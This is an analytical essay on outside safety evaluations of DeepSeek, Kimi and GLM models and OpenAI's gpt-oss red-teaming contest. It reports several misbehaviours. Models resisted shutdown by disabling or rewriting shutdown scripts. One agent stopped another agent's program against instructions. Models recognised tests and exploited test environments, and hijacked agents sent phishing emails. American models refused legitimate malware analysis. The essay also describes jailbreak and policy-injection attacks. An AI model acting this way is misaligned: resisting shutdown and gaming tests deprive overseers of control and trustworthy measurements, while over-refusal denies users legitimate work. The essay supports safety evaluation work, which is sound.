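In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task, and some R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails in the simulation.

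The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so readers may reasonably want confirmation from a less interested party. DeepSeek's own figure for R1 under jailbreaks is close enough to the announced figure to provide some confirmation.

According to CAISI, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, even though V3.1 was newer and more capable. After eight months of outside criticism, DeepSeek still had not released a model that resisted common jailbreaks.

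DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier but published no results for its safeguards, so the 94% figure has no direct update. The research group FAR.AI did test the safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The slowest took an attacker about two and a half hours, and the jailbroken model was nearly as capable as usual.

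One of the attacks was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. It worked on V4 Pro without changes.

In October 2026, the Beijing organisation Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 as an agent through DeepSeek's public API, without funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, it still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it.

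The 2% figure is useful to firms that build agents, because they can add such an instruction themselves. It's less reassuring about the training, since a model that accepted human control would not need a reminder.

### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned a test from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, November 2026) covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on August 13. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or change the findings and had no veto. The two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia may still hope for more work from DeepSeek, but it published many findings that were unfavorable to the company.

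Concordia compared the August version with the April one and with models from three other labs (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol). It tested V4 Pro through an API, with and without extra guardrails.

| Domain | What Concordia found in the August version |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit weaknesses, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
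| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long |

Safety had improved substantially since April. For example, the August version was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, although the other labs' models were still clearly better at this. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

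Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the approach to suit the model, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

These ranges are wide enough to allow either partial or full recovery in a given domain. A domain that lost 65 points and regained 18.2 would still be down 46.8, while one that lost 40 and regained 47.3 would have recovered completely. There is no such recovery when someone runs the downloaded model without guardrails.

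To avoid being shut down, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is almost the same as Fangcun's 39%, probably by coincidence, since the models and tests were different. But two separate groups have now found that DeepSeek's recent models often resist shutdown in tests.

#### When the model recognises the test

Concordia AI warns that V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on two well-known sets of scenarios about misaligned agents and resistance to shutdown. Fangcun gave the same warning about V4.1 Flash. If $a$ is the share of tests that a model recognises, the rate that the tester measures is

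$$r = a\,r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

If V4 Pro recognised half of the shutdown tests and never rewrote the script in those, it would have to rewrite it in 80% of the others to reach 40% overall. If it instead treated the tests it recognised as a game and rewrote the script in 60% of them, the rate in the others would be only 20%. The measured 40% could therefore greatly understate or overstate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

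Concordia AI also saw V4 Pro try to get around the tests by searching directly for answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Few exact shortcuts were available, so this probably didn't distort the scores much. The behavior is still a bad sign in an agent that a company might give access to real systems.

### Did outside criticism cause the improvement?

FAR.AI published its attacks on V4 Pro in May 2026, and the safer version followed in August. DeepSeek may have read about the attacks and trained the model to resist them, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

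DeepSeek advertised other changes. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card, announces "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities" and better performance in production. In the more specific card for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek writes that it did not change the post-training algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data, including the large-scale generation of tasks for agents. Either model's data could have included safety examples, but neither card attributes any change to an outside finding.

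The improvement has other plausible explanations. The April model was a preview, so DeepSeek may have planned further safety training before anyone outside had tested it. Its own staff could also have found the same failures. Concordia's report can't be the cause, since it came out three months after the version Concordia tested and a month after V4.1 Flash-1017. The report could influence DeepSeek's next model. About a week after the report, DeepSeek published a release policy that covers similar risks, though such a policy presumably takes longer than a week to write.

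The old V3.2 jailbreak is evidence against a working feedback loop. It was public and needed no skill to copy, yet it still worked every time on V4 Pro, the next major model. Struppek and colleagues write that any updates to the safeguards failed to address a publicly known weakness. DeepSeek may have ignored the jailbreak, or may have trained V4 Pro on it without success.

There is one documented case of DeepSeek responding to outsiders. DeepSeek clarified how it described R1's training data and safety in response to comments from *Nature*'s expert reviewers on the R1 paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outsiders learned more about R1, but the model did not change.

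Meta said it had heard complaints about Llama 2's refusals and linked them to a change in training, which is better evidence that outside feedback influenced a model. The evidence would be strongest if a lab named the outside finding and said what it changed in response, and the original tester then repeated the same test on the new version.

### Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes closer to that standard than DeepSeek's models but still falls short. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attempting offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model as helping with both without objection.

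K3 was not especially good at hacking. TechInformed reports that it never ran code of its own choosing in 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, although the closed American ones ran without their usual external safeguards. Moonshot later published K3's weights.

Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data for its next model, K3.1 Pro, addresses the same danger. But the cut reduced the model's hacking skill, whereas the institutes had criticised K3's safeguards. A lab whose models were getting better at hacking might have made the same cut without any outside test, so the order of events is at most weak evidence that the tests led to the change.

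It is also hard to tell whether Moonshot's safeguards are getting better or worse. CAISI evaluated the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but its published results covered capability, political censorship and downloads, not how readily the model would help with an attack. There is therefore no earlier figure to compare with K3's.

The results for Z.ai are more encouraging, though their cause is no clearer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

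GLM-5.2 did much worse when the malicious purpose wasn't stated. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked an agent to build working exploits. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Training the next model only on the 30 malicious requests wouldn't fix how it handles requests whose malicious purpose isn't stated.

Z.ai did not publish its own results on safeguards or hijacking. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company was responding to criticism of Chinese models, following its own plan or benefiting from some other change in training. It has since released GLM-5.3, which Concordia used as a comparison for DeepSeek, but that comparison doesn't show what Z.ai did about CAISI's findings.

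### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, the day OpenAI released gpt-oss, it opened a public red-teaming contest for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with $500,000 in prizes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries (MCML, *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge*, 2025).

Weedon (2025) explains in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. Searching for these is a good way to find what an internal red team has missed, but it gives contestants little reason to measure how often a known failure occurs or to check whether an old one has gone away. A lab needs to do both to know if its next model is safer.

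Some entries exposed weaknesses in the training method. Charles Ye and a teammate showed that gpt-oss, which reasons about a safety policy before answering, could treat invented policy reasoning in a user's message as its own. They supported this by examining the model's internal activity, and found that the attack also worked on the closed o4-mini. Durner calls this entry a favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The entry from MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, attacked the same kind of reasoning-based safeguard.

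The contest ended with a workshop where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic gave opening talks and fifteen teams presented their work. Durner, who also presented, does not mention OpenAI changing any model as a result of the contest, so the documented outcome is a set of public findings that any lab can use.

### What outside findings can't fix

A finding can improve only versions that the lab hasn't released yet. People had downloaded R1 more than 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*. Downloads don't measure how many copies are in use, because one firm can download a model many times and many people try a model once. If the plumber's invoicing app still runs on R1, everything the early testers found still applies to it, however much safer V4 is. The firm might have no reason to switch if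 the app works.

Publishing an attack can also make things worse for people with old copies. When FAR.AI reports a jailbreak in a closed model, the lab can fix it before the details come out, but no one can fix every copy of V4 Pro. FAR.AI says it reports weaknesses to developers when they can patch them and shares unpatchable ones with the wider community so that firms can at least add a guardrail.

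Labs have even less control over versions that outsiders have altered. CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it attacked the model only with prompts, while a user who hosts the weights can remove the refusals altogether. If someone publishes a version altered this way, Z.ai can't repair it, and testing it would give Z.ai little guidance on what to change in GLM-5.3.

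#### Testing a model or testing a service

Many outsiders test open-weight models through the lab's API because the largest models need expensive hardware. Fangcun, FAR.AI and Concordia all used APIs. An API may add filters to the model, so a good result could come from a filter that the downloaded version lacks. A lab could also tighten those filters between two tests, which would make the model seem safer even though its weights hadn't changed.

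CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and running them on its own servers, and it warns that tests through an API may give different results. Testers who run the weights themselves have to set the model up properly. CAISI used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its own users, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. In its safeguard tests, however, the American models ran with their companies' external filters on. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between a download without filters and a hosted service, but it is weaker evidence of which lab trained its model better.

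Testing a model and its guard together can also make a finding less useful to the lab. In an earlier contest at the DEF CON security conference, competitors attacked Ai2's OLMo behind a separate guard model, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If an attack fails in that setup, the result doesn't show whether OLMo would have refused without the guard. Ai2 would need to test the two separately to know which one to improve.

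*China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and sandbox. Outside tests of the model alone miss those parts, and the firm that assembles the system may never publish its own tests.

#### Criticism that points one way

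Most of these tests count harmful answers but don't measure whether a model helps with legitimate requests. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate. Hall reports that the models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model. A lab that trains its next model only to do well on these tests could lose users like Hugging Face.

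#### Testing before release

The simplest way to make outside findings more useful is to get them earlier. According to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun test its Hy4 model before release. At that stage, a lab can still retrain the model and have it retested before anyone downloads it. Concordia's report on V4 Pro arrived more than three months after the August release, too late to change that version.
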